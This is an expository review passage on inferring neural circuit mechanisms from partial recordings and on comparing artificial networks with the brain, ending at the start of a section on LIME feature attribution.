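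The same data also fit a circuit with a real connection. Suppose A has a variance of 2 and drives B, so that B = A/2 + e, where the noise e has a variance of 1.5. The variances are again 2, the covariance is again 1, and if all the signals are normally distributed, the two circuits produce pairs of values with exactly the same probabilities. So does a third circuit, in which B drives A. Timing may not distinguish the circuits, because a hidden signal that reaches A a few milliseconds before B makes A's activity a predictor of B's.

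Stimulating A would distinguish the first two circuits. If A drives B, an extra unit of activity in A raises B by half a unit on average. If A and B only share an input, B does not change.

Stimulation still leaves some ambiguity. If A excites an unrecorded neuron that excites B, stimulating A will increase B's activity. A model that represents this as a direct connection from A to B would capture the effective connectivity but not the anatomy.

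Recording more neurons helps if they receive the same hidden signal. If n further neurons each carry h plus private noise of unit variance, controlling for all of them reduces the correlation between A and B to 1/(n + 2).

| Further neurons that receive h | Remaining correlation between A and B |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.1 |
| 98 | 0.01 |

A thousand further neurons that have nothing to do with h would leave the correlation at 0.5.

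*A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (2013) calls this problem the major roadblock to inferring connections. It proposes recording one small group of neurons briefly, then another, until most of the network has been recorded. A fitted model then combines the recordings. The approach works in simulations but requires the connections to stay the same from the first recording to the last.

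A hidden signal can also distort estimates of a neuron's *tuning*, its response to a stimulus or another outside variable. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* looks at models that estimate tuning and couplings together. Slowly changing unrecorded activity causes systematic errors in both, and the estimates are worse for strongly coupled neurons.

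### False connections with every neuron recorded

Das and Fiete (2020) found in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* that these errors persist even when an experimenter records the entire circuit.

The simulated neurons were arranged in a ring. The strength of each connection depended only on the distance between the two neurons, and a single factor scaled all the connections up or down. When the connections were weak, the neurons mostly followed their input, as in a sensory circuit. When the connections were strong, the ring could sustain activity by itself, as a memory circuit must, and the activity settled into evenly spaced bumps. Neurons in different bumps were then active together even though they were not connected.

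Das and Fiete gave the inference methods unlimited data on the activity of every neuron. Even sophisticated methods were biased towards inferring connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected, because the models they assumed did not match how the simulated neurons behaved. Some mismatch is inevitable with real neurons.

A method that assumes linear responses can infer a connection between two unconnected neurons even when their shared input is fully recorded. Suppose neuron C sends 0, 1 or 2 units of input to both A and B, equally often, and A and B each respond with 1 if they receive 2 units and with 0 otherwise, plus some independent noise. The fitted line predicts −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6 for the three inputs, so its errors are 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6 for both neurons. Because these errors are the same, the residuals of A and B are correlated, and the method infers a connection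 between them.

In *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, Yoon (2025) measured such errors in a similar ring of 100 neurons. He simulated eight minutes of activity and compared a GLM with a graph neural network, which learns how signals pass between neurons while estimating the connections. The table gives his results for neurons that fire when their input crosses a threshold, with all 100 recorded. An error of zero would mean perfect recovery, and a higher prediction score is better.

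| Simulated ring | GLM: connection error | Graph network: connection error | Graph network: prediction (bits per spike) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several bumps, no outside signal | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.882 |
| Several bumps, outside signal | 0.259 | 0.073 | 0.916 |
| One bump, outside signal | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.652 |

The GLM's error halved when different connections produced a single bump, as expected if correlations between distant bumps had contributed to the error. The more flexible network did much better throughout, which supports the idea that model mismatch contributed to the GLM's error.

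The first two rows also show that better spike prediction doesn't guarantee better estimates of the connections. The outside signal made the spikes easier to predict but the estimated connections slightly less accurate. Yoon suggests that the signal determined most of the spike times, so the connections between neurons explained less of them.

The same thing happened when Yoon recorded only 60 or 80 of the neurons and added as many as 20 unobserved ones to the model. Each addition improved the predictions, but by less and less. The connection error fell at first and then levelled off or rose, because the recorded activity did little to constrain the extra neurons. Yoon does not claim that the circuits he infers are the only ones that fit.

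Das and Fiete propose changing the data instead of the model. An experimenter would briefly suppress the whole circuit, then record it before it settled back into its usual pattern, while the misleading correlations between bumps were still weak. They suggest that, with enough of this data, a simple correlation method could do better than a sophisticated method using ordinary recordings. The experimenter would only need to apply one crude disturbance to all the neurons, rather than stimulate them individually.

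### A chain that looks like a line attractor

Some researchers want to know only what kind of mechanism a circuit uses, rather than list its connections. For example, they might want to know whether the circuit can hold a memory by sustaining its own activity. Qian and colleagues tested whether recording from part of a circuit is enough to determine even this.

They simulated two circuits that keep a running total of an input signal, as a cash register does. The first is a *line attractor*, in which a pattern of activity excites itself just enough to cancel its own decay. If the pattern's strength is z, the input is u and the pattern feeds back a fraction λ of itself, then

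τ dz/dt = −z + λz + u,

where τ is the time in which a single neuron's activity fades. The pattern fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.99 this is 100τ, and for λ = 1 the pattern never fades, so the input simply accumulates.

The second circuit is a *feedforward chain*, in which each pattern excites the next one but not itself. Each pattern fades within about τ, so the memory lasts as long as the signal takes to travel down the chain, about D × τ for D patterns. A single pattern may span many neurons, so the chain is not obvious from recordings.

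Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit. They fitted a *latent linear dynamical system*, which treats the recorded activity as a mixture of a few unobserved variables that change according to linear equations. With five such variables, the fitted models reproduced the recorded activity of both circuits very well.

The fitted models also made both circuits look like line attractors. Earlier researchers had defined a "line attractor score" as log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants in the fitted model, and had taken any score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second-longest. The result was roughly correct for the first circuit but wrong for the chain, which has no slow pattern.

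The mistake arises partly because the model has only five variables. A chain of five can hold a signal for only about 5τ, so to fit a longer memory, the model has to make one variable sustain itself.

Hidden neurons can produce the same illusion in a circuit of two. Suppose that neuron x drives neuron y with a weight w, and that both receive independent noise of equal strength:

τ dx/dt = −x + noise, τ dy/dt = −y + wx + noise.

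An experimenter records only y, which does not excite itself, for an unlimited time and fits a model that allows self-excitation. Qian and colleagues' general formula for linear networks gives the estimated self-excitation as w²/(2 + w²). With w = 4, this is about 0.89, and the fitted time constant is 9τ. The estimate is wrong because x is usually high when y is high and keeps pushing y up, and this push appears in the fit as y's own persistence.

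The method recovers the correct structure when the connections are symmetric, so that each neuron affects another as strongly as the other affects it. The classic line attractor has such connections. A circuit with a real line attractor should therefore produce a fitted model that contains one, but some circuits without one would too. This matters because several recent papers have relied on such models to propose that line attractors accumulate internal drives or rewards. In nonlinear networks, Qian and colleagues found that partial recording could also give the fitted model stable states and repeating cycles that the true circuit lacked.

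An experimenter could test for a line attractor by pushing the activity a short way along the supposed line. The activity should stay at its new value if the circuit is a line attractor, whereas in a chain the disturbed pattern should fade within about τ as the signal moves on.

### Many circuits, one rhythm

The crab's stomach circuit is small enough that researchers can record all its main types of neuron and simulate it in some detail. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric network, with one cell each for the pacemaker group, LP and PY. The versions combined several variants of each cell with several strengths for each synapse.

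A version counted as pyloric if its cells fired in the right order and the lengths of its cycle, its bursts and the gaps between them fell within the ranges recorded from lobsters. Some versions with almost indistinguishable rhythms differed widely in their cells and synapses. This result goes further than the hidden-input example because the activity doesn't determine how strong the synapses are, even though the observer can see every cell in the model and knows which synapses exist.

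Later models also produce similar rhythms from very different parameters. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a set of simplified pyloric circuits all had the same firing order and similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a related study of three cells and seven inhibitory synapses, found that changing the synapses disturbs the rhythm less than changing the cells' intrinsic conductances. If so, the rhythm must be an especially poor guide to the strength of the synapses.

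A model can vary in ways that a living animal may not, so models alone can't show whether real circuits with the same rhythm also differ internally. The circuits' responses to stress give some evidence that they do. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* describes experiments on the crab's pacemaker neurons, isolated from the rest of the circuit. At moderate temperatures, the neurons behaved similarly across animals. Above about 23°C, the rhythm sped up in some animals, slowed down in others, and stopped altogether in many.

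*Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* reports a comparable effect for acidity. The rhythm generally survived a wide range of pH, but the pH at which it failed varied greatly between animals. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that crabs had a regular pyloric rhythm at 21°C, but that heat tolerance depended on habitat.

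These experiments show that circuits with similar activity under ordinary conditions can behave differently under stress, which is hard to explain if their hidden settings are the same. But the experiments do not measure those settings, and the animals might differ under stress for other reasons, such as damage during dissection.

### Describing a population without its wiring

Many neuroscientists fit models to population activity to predict it and reproduce its dynamics. They don't claim that the models match the wiring, so these failures are not necessarily a problem for them. Their models describe the activity of hundreds of neurons with a few *latent variables*, like the five in the models that Qian and colleagues fitted. *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews such models, including LFADS, which uses a recurrent network to turn spikes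 into smooth trajectories of a few variables.

The hidden-input example shows why latent-variable models can succeed where wiring inference fails. Averaging A and B partly cancels their noise, so the average has a correlation of √(2/3), or about 0.82, with the shared signal h. The average of 100 such neurons has a correlation of 0.995 with h. A latent-variable model estimates the same signal that creates thousands of false connections in a wiring diagram. A device that moves a cursor according to h would work equally well however the neurons were connected.

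The defence holds as long as nobody interprets the latent variables as a mechanism. The model that Qian and colleagues fitted to the feedforward chain described the recorded activity well, and the only error was to conclude from it that the circuit was a line attractor.

Even when the data can't identify individual synapses, they may determine some overall properties of a circuit, such as how strongly its neurons drive one another. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a model of the motor cortex to the average course of population activity. Networks with no connections between their neurons fitted about as well as strongly connected ones, because a suitable external input could compensate for the missing connections.

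Variation around the average can be more informative than the average itself. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* uses three statistics of the variances and covariances among neurons. A model with recurrence strength of about 0.82 matched all three. When the researchers cut the strength to 0.1 and increased the outside input to compensate, the model still matched two of them but was far off on the third. Within that family of models, the data rule out weak recurrence but do not identify any individual connection.

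### How many neurons, and which perturbations

The number of neurons one needs to record depends on what one wants to know and on which neurons one records. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an unusually favourable case, in which the experimenter already knows the true equations of the latent variables and how each recorded neuron relates to them. Even then, a reconstruction from one set of neurons can differ greatly from the truth if the sample is extremely sparse. Larger recordings reduce this error, but they would not reduce the errors that Das and Fiete found with every neuron recorded.

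Perturbing a circuit can be more useful than recording more neurons, and the perturbation can sometimes be crude. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation in grid cells* combines recordings of a few grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position, with a disturbance of the whole circuit to distinguish between several models of how the cells are connected. According to a published review, the method mostly separates variants of one type of model, in which the animal's velocity alone drives the circuit. A perturbation chosen to distinguish between some models may provide little evidence about others.

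In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) built a direct test by simulating two circuits, each with 250 neurons in area A and 250 in area B. Signals ran only from A to B in one circuit and in both directions in the other. The researchers adjusted the circuits so that each neuron had almost the same average activity in both, and in both circuits the two areas became active together on about half of the trials.

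They then fitted two kinds of network to recordings of all 500 neurons. In the generic network, any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. In the biologically constrained network, neurons produced spikes, each neuron either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them, and inhibitory neurons could act only within their own area. The generic network matched new, undisturbed trials slightly better.

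The ranking reversed when the researchers switched area B on or off, which they had not done in the training data. On average, the generic network's prediction of the change in the frequency of active trials was off by 48.5 percentage points, and the constrained network's by 7. In the one-way circuit, switching off B should have had no effect on A, but in the generic network it made A active on every trial.

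Real brains gave a smaller difference. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted the same kinds of network to 1,500 neurons from six areas of the mouse cortex and predicted how often mice would lick for water when experimenters switched off one area at a time. The generic network's average error was 21 percentage points and the constrained network's was 16. The constraints on the signs and reach of connections accounted for most of the improvement. (Knowing which connections exist can help even more: in the simulated fish of *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), it allowed a fitted model to recover their signs and relative strengths.)

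Theorists have also begun to work out what perturbations can guarantee. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which recordings with known interventions determine the dynamics of the latent variables up to an *affine map*. Another description z′ = Mz + c, which stretches, mixes and shifts the variables, would therefore fit equally well. The guarantee can hold even when some measurements are missing. In a study of electrodes in human brains, the researchers had to discard the signal at each stimulated site because the stimulation overwhelmed the electrode. They proved that the dynamics remain identifiable if, among other conditions, the data also include periods without stimulation. An affine map leaves the decay rates of a linear system unchanged, so a slow variable remains slow in every equivalent description. But it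 can mix the variables, as a change of state variables can in Kalman's theory, so no single latent variable has to correspond to a particular group of neurons.

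## Artificial networks as models of the brain

Researchers fitted the models in the last section to recordings of neurons. They can also train a network without neural data, on a task that animals perform, and then check whether its units respond as neurons do. Most of this work concerns the *ventral visual pathway*, a chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Signals pass from area V1, where many neurons respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A researcher can easily work out an object's category, position and size from the activity of IT neurons.

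### From labelled photographs to neurons

The researcher first trains a network to sort photographs into categories, typically the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and then fixes its weights. Next, the researcher shows one set of images to both the network and a monkey, and records the activity of the network's units and the monkey's neurons. No unit corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researcher takes one *layer*, a group of units at the same stage of processing, and fits a weighted sum of their activity to each neuron's responses. Finally, the researcher tests these weighted sums on images that weren't used to fit them.

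To write this in symbols, let X be a table with one row for each image and one column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the neurons. The fitted weights β̂ are the values of β that minimise

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how heavy it is. A late layer of the well-known network AlexNet has 4,096 units, so without a penalty it could fit the responses to 2,560 images almost perfectly even if those responses were random. A neuron's score is

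r(Xβ̂, Y),

the correlation between its predicted and recorded responses to the new images. Researchers usually take the median score over all the neurons in an area and report the layer that does best.

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) reviews the results that made this procedure popular. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that the top layer of a network trained to categorise objects explained about half of the variance in the responses of IT neurons. An intermediate layer was the best match for V4. The network was not trained on neural data, but the weighted sums were fitted to it.

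Yamins and colleagues also tested idealised models that had perfect knowledge of each object's category, and these predicted IT neurons substantially less well than the network did. This suggests that the network's match to IT neurons doesn't reflect only the categories. Categories alone could produce some of the match. If a neuron fires 20 times for a face and five times for anything else, any network that separates faces from other objects can predict its firing, however it recognises them.

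The order of the layers also tends to follow the order of the brain areas. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, earlier layers predicted V4 better and later layers predicted IT better, with peak correlations of 0.95 and 0.88 after correction for noise. This order depends on what the network learns, not only on its design. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1 did, but that both areas matched the same layer when a network of the same design was untrained or had learned to find edges or solve jigsaws.

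Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict shared recordings from monkeys, and researchers have drawn conclusions about the brain's architecture from similar comparisons. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) gives two examples. One group argued that the ventral pathway relies on recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted its neurons better. Another found that purely feedforward networks matched the brain better than networks with branches or shortcuts, and concluded that feedforward connections are important. Both arguments assume that a network with the same kind of connections as the brain will get a higher score.

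### Comparing responses without fitting weights

A second popular measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the two tables directly. After subtracting the mean from each column, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator measures how strongly the units vary together with the neurons, and the denominator scales the result so that identical tables score 1. Equivalently, CKA is high if pairs of images that produce similar responses in the network also do so in the brain.

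To see how the two measures differ, suppose a brain area has two neurons whose responses, a and b, are uncorrelated and equally variable.

| Units in the network layer | Regression score | CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, b | 1 | 1 |
| a, 3b | 1 | 0.78 |
| a, b, c, d (c and d unrelated to the area) | 1 | 0.71 |

Regression can shrink 3b to b and give c and d a weight of zero, so all three layers get a perfect score. CKA has no weights to adjust, so its score reflects the differences. A perfect regression score therefore shows that a layer contains everything needed to predict the neurons, but the layer may also contain much that the brain area lacks.

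### Replacing the brain with a known network

Han and colleagues first ran 15 networks on the Brain-Score recordings. Eleven were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other four were *transformers*, which use an operation called attention to combine information from distant parts of the image. Despite these differences, the networks' regression scores were very close, with a standard deviation of 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. The scores differed clearly only for V1, where the three best networks were VOneNets, a family whose designers had built in known properties of V1.

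Either the networks are about equally good models of V2, V4 and IT, or the score misses the differences between them. Brain recordings can't show which is true, because nobody knows the brain's true architecture. Han and colleagues therefore replaced the brain with networks whose architecture they knew.

| Network | Main feature of the architecture |
| --- | --- |
| AlexNet, VGG11 | Convolution |
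| ResNet18 | Convolution, with connections that skip over layers |
| CORnet-S | Convolution, with recurrent connections |
| ViT-B/32 | Attention |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Full connections, alternately between image patches and between features |

The test treated each network in turn as the brain and compared how well all six architectures predicted it. The correct architecture was therefore always among the candidates, usually as a second copy trained from different random initial weights, though the MLP-Mixer copy had identical weights. The test used 3,200 images of synthetic objects and a sample of 3,000 units from each layer.

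These conditions were much better than in a real experiment. The networks had no noise, and Han and colleagues estimated that a sample as sparse as a typical single-neuron recording would contain 1 to 200 units per layer.

Regression identified the correct architecture for most layers, but it failed for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S predicted some layers of ResNet18 better than another ResNet18 did. A neuroscientist with those recordings would have concluded that the system was recurrent, although ResNet18 has no recurrent connections. For many other layers, the correct architecture predicted best, but at least one wrong architecture was not significantly worse.

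CKA did better, giving the correct architecture the highest score for every target. Some margins were narrow, even for MLP-Mixer, where the top-scoring candidate had the same weights as the target. The margins grew when Han and colleagues included all the target's units instead of 3,000 per layer, so recording more neurons should make CKA more reliable.

To measure how clearly a score singles out the correct architecture, they used an *identifiability index*:

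(score of the correct architecture − mean score of the others) / (score of the correct architecture + mean score of the others).

If the correct architecture scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. It is zero if the correct architecture does no better than the average of the others.

The index was generally higher for deeper layers, and it depended heavily on the images. Photographs and synthetic objects gave higher values than pictures of texture and noise, even for early layers. Brain-Score used texture and noise to compare models of V1 and V2. The texture set contained only 135 images, while each of the other sets contained at least 3,000. This may account for part of the difference.

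Scientists want to know about the brain's broad features, such as whether it uses something like attention, and don't expect any candidate model to match it in every detail. Han and colleagues tested whether such features can be identified using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, none of which had exactly the same architecture as the target. The table gives the number of target layers for which the two families' scores did not differ significantly.

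| Target | Layers | Undecided by CKA | Undecided by regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

The families' average scores differed for most layers, but the scores of individual networks overlapped for almost every layer. A researcher who compared one convolutional network with one transformer could easily have chosen the wrong family.

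Higher scores on the same tests may not solve the problem, because AlexNet already predicted the monkey's neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. Han and colleagues suggest designing images to distinguish particular architectures. For example, if changing one corner of an image alters a unit's response to the opposite corner, the unit must combine information from both, which a network with only local connections could not do at that stage.

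### Rival models of sentence processing

The same difficulty arises in studies of language. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* (Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin, 2022) discusses an experiment in which people heard sentences such as "old dogs chase cats" at a steady rate of four words a second. The magnetic signal from their brains had the expected peak at four cycles a second. It also had peaks at two cycles a second, the rate of the phrases ("old dogs" and "chase cats"), and at one cycle a second, the rate of the sentences. The sound contained neither of these slower rhythms.

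Other researchers reproduced all three peaks with a model that does not represent sentences, so the peaks may not be evidence that the brain assembles words into phrases and sentences. They used *word2vec*, which gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The third word of every four is a verb, and verbs have similar numbers, so a pattern still repeats once a second. A model that explicitly represents the relations between words also produces the peaks, and Ten Oever and colleagues found a sentence-rate peak in a network trained to mark up grammatical structure.

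The peaks therefore do not distinguish between these models, but other evidence can help. The brain responds differently to sentences and to lists of words, so it probably does not process words only one by one. Ten Oever and colleagues also cite studies, using more natural sentences, in which models that build grammatical structure predicted brain activity better than sequential models did.

### Tests that vary the stimulus

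Jeffrey Bowers, one of Centaur's critics, and his colleagues object to how researchers test networks as models of human vision. According to *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, they argue that experimenters should change one feature of the stimulus at a time and compare the effects on networks and people. Psychologists have studied human vision this way for decades, and networks often fail to reproduce their findings. For example, if a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people tend to call it a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant.

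Passing such a test would still leave some doubt. The same paper found that people and convolutional networks responded alike to changes in the energy of a stimulus, and it suggests that the stimulus, rather than a shared mechanism, may be responsible for the similarity. Researchers also can't always tell which failures matter. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) argue in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* that researchers often do not know which human functions a network should reproduce, so they cannot say what would count as falsifying it. A network that isn't fooled by an optical illusion might be a poor model of human vision, or the illusion might have nothing to do with the function being modelled.

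Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a test that does not require choosing a feature in advance. They created *metamers* for artificial networks. Metamers are physically different stimuli that have the same effect on a system, like two lights that match in a colour-matching experiment.

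Researchers began with a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog, and recorded the activity it produced at one stage of a network. They then took an image of random noise and gradually changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Later stages receive their input from the matched stage, so their activity matched too, and the network classified the altered noise as a dog. If a person's visual system ignores the same differences as the network, the person should also see a dog.

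People could usually recognise metamers made from early stages, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance (1 in 16) at the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. All ten visual networks that Feather and colleagues tested showed this decline, including two that ranked first and second on a neural prediction benchmark at the time. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results with sounds.

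This test is lenient, because people only had to put the metamer in the same category as the original, not find the two indistinguishable. It also exposes an error that regression scores can miss. The original and its metamer produce almost the same activity in a layer, so any weighted sum of that layer's units predicts almost the same response to both. If people see a dog in one image and noise in the other, their brains must respond to them differently somewhere. But a benchmark of ordinary images only never tests the prediction for the noise.

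Feather and colleagues could make a network's metamers more recognisable by changing its training or architecture, though never as recognisable as natural images. Some of these changes did not improve the network's predictions of neural responses. How well people recognised a network's metamers was also closely related to how well other networks recognised them. If the network ignored only the differences that its task requires it to ignore, other networks trained on the same task should have recognised its metamers. Their failure suggests that each network also ignores some differences specific to that network.

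### Comparing a network with a second monkey

Cao and Yamins defend the networks as models of mechanism. They start from other philosophers' requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of the real mechanism and that the relations between the variables correspond to causes and effects. A sceptic may object that a weighted sum of hundreds of artificial units does not correspond to any part of a brain.

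Their answer is that neurons in different monkeys do not match one to one either. To say that IT in one monkey resembles IT in another, a neuroscientist already needs some way to translate between them. The usual choice is

response of neuron i in monkey T = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ × (response of neuron j in monkey S),

where the sum runs over the recorded neurons of monkey S, and aⱼᵢ is the contribution of neuron j. If this is a fair way to compare two monkeys, Cao and Yamins argue, it is also a fair way to compare a monkey with a network. It also sets a reasonable target, because a model need not predict a monkey better than another monkey can. They cite an unpublished estimate of about 0.8 for the correlation between monkeys' IT neurons, compared with about 0.7 for the 2014 network.

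Cao and Yamins add a second requirement, that the model must perform the task on new images. The two requirements exclude many good predictors. In theory, a network with a single enormous layer can imitate any deep network, but it has no intermediate layers to match V4. Other researchers have trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the responses of one cortical neuron. Cao and Yamins do not count it as a model of that neuron's mechanism, because its layers do not correspond to parts of the cell.

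They admit that nobody has recorded enough neurons to show that a linear mapping is the right way to translate one monkey's neural responses into another's. A linear mapping may be too permissive, especially in V1, where a weighted sum of edge-detecting neurons does not necessarily detect edges. They also think a complete model may need feedback connections, which the networks they discuss lack.

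The comparison with a second monkey is a good reason to allow weighted sums, but it does not show which network is right. As in Kalman's theory, a linear change of variables can make connections appear or disappear. The nonlinear steps between the networks' layers limit such changes. Even so, Han and colleagues found that a recurrent network could outscore a feedforward one at predicting a feedforward target. When they compared networks with real neurons, the scores were nearly the same, although the networks differed in ways that Cao and Yamins would count as differences of mechanism.

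### Prediction and understanding

The networks might still help scientists to understand the brain, even if the scores do not identify its architecture. Chirimuuta argues that accurate prediction comes at a cost to understanding. Her clearest example is the motor cortex. In the 1980s, researchers predicted a monkey's arm movements by treating each neuron as a vote for its preferred direction:

predicted movement = Σ (firing rate of neuron i) × (preferred direction of neuron i).

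If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 30 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times, the model predicts a mostly downward movement, about 18° to the left. Anyone can estimate this prediction before calculating it. Researchers used the model for decades, although it wrongly assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread. Recurrent networks now control a cursor faster and more accurately, but their users have to run the network to find out how a given change in firing will alter the movement.

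She finds the same trend in vision, where convolutional networks now predict responses to natural scenes better than simple filter models do. She expects this trade-off between accuracy and understanding to last. Even if someone extracted the equation a network computes, it would have too many nonlinear terms for a scientist to see what follows from it. She thinks a simplified model that is partly false can provide more understanding than an accurate one.

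Her claim covers models of what neurons compute. It applies only partly to the networks on Brain-Score, because some of their builders also want the layers to match the anatomy of the ventral pathway.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models are often harder to understand, but deny that scientists therefore understand the brain less well. They distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand something else. In their example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob perfectly understands his model, which adds up two numbers, but it predicts poorly. Alice's model includes all five factors, each with its own weight. When she uses it, she makes arithmetic mistakes and leaves out the fifth factor, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better.

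The example proves less than it is meant to. It uses the accuracy of predictions as the measure of understanding, but Chirimuuta argues that accurate prediction and understanding do not always go together. Alice also knows which factor each of her numbers represents, whereas the user of a large network usually has to discover this and may not be able to.

"The Black-Box Approach in Neuroscience and Machine Learning" is more convincing when it describes how scientists combine several models. In a study of working memory, Kozachkov and colleagues compared recurrent networks with and without connections whose strength changed briefly with use. Both kinds could hold a memory despite distractions. Those with the changing connections worked better after losing some of their connections, and their activity was more like that of the monkey prefrontal cortex. This comparison showed what the changing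 connections contribute without requiring the researchers to read every weight. It doesn't prove that the brain uses the same feature, but it gives experimenters a specific hypothesis to test.

Chirimuuta is probably right that a large network will remain harder to understand than a simple formula, but that doesn't mean neuroscience as a whole must give up understanding for accuracy. Researchers can dissect an accurate network, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did with their model of the retina, or compare several versions of it. They can also keep using simple formulas.

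### A model of the mouse visual cortex

The networks on Brain-Score are mostly *task-driven*: their features come from training on a task such as recognising objects. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* contrasts them with *data-driven* models, which learn all their features from neural recordings. Data-driven models have become the most accurate for the mouse.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) present the largest example in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice watching videos. Their network has four parts. One computes what the mouse sees from the position of its eyes, and another processes its running and pupil size. A large *core* turns this information into visual features, and a readout combines the features to predict each neuron's activity.

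Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then fixed its weights and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. For comparison, they trained complete networks on the new mice alone. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings.

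| Test | Accuracy | Video needed with the shared core | Video needed without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New natural videos | Above 0.65 | Less than 30 minutes | More than 60 minutes |
| Drifting striped patches | Above 0.55 | 16 minutes | More than 60 minutes |

The striped patches are an *out-of-distribution* test, which uses a kind of input absent from the training data, in this case anything other than natural videos. The shared core also improved predictions for flashing dots, moving dots, moving noise and still photographs. A model that had merely memorised regularities of natural videos would probably not have passed so many different tests, so these results are stronger evidence than a good score on more videos. However, all the tests used visual stimuli in an intact brain, so they did not show whether the network would predict the effect of silencing some of the neurons.

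Wang and colleagues also compared the model with anatomy. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded the activity of neurons in a mouse and then mapped the same tissue in fine detail, covering more than 70,000 neurons. Wang and colleagues could accurately identify anatomically defined types of excitatory neuron from what the model had learned about each neuron's activity. In related studies, the model also helped predict the shapes of neurons' branches and which neurons were connected by synapses.

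These results show that the model captures properties of individual neurons that are related to their structure, but not that the core is wired like the cortex. The core consists of convolutions and a type of recurrent unit that engineers designed, and nobody matched its internal connections to those of the mouse. If neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, any model that describes those responses well enough could help to predict the connections, even if its own wiring is different.

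Some design details also affected accuracy much less than the amount of data did. On data from an earlier study, the network was 25–46% more accurate than the previous best model of its kind, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the larger dataset. Replacing the core's three-dimensional convolutions, which include time, with two-dimensional ones reduced accuracy by only 0.88%. Removing the part that corrects for eye position reduced it by 2.3%, and removing the part that tracks behaviour reduced it by 2.8%.

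A higher score may therefore reflect more training data rather than a more brain-like design. Comparisons can still be informative when the models differ in one important respect. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, a network trained to predict the next moment of its visual input developed several response properties found in visual cortex and matched neurons better than networks trained with other goals. The paper presents this as evidence that prediction is an organising principle of the visual cortex. The result favours prediction over the other goals tested, but a network trained with an untested goal might have matched the neurons equally well.

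## Explaining a trained model from its answers

A bank that buys a credit-scoring model may not have access to its weights, and would probably learn little from reading them. But it can submit as many invented applications as it likes and record the scores. A trained model is easier to test this way than a neuron, because the model doesn't tire or die and usually gives the same answer to the same query.

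Several popular *feature attribution* methods use such queries to explain one prediction at a time. They give each feature, such as an applicant's income or a word in a message, a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates another system's outputs. The surrogate only has to be accurate near the input in question. For a program that classifies messages, the steps are:

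1. Take one message and make thousands of copies, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Submit every copy to the program and record its answer.
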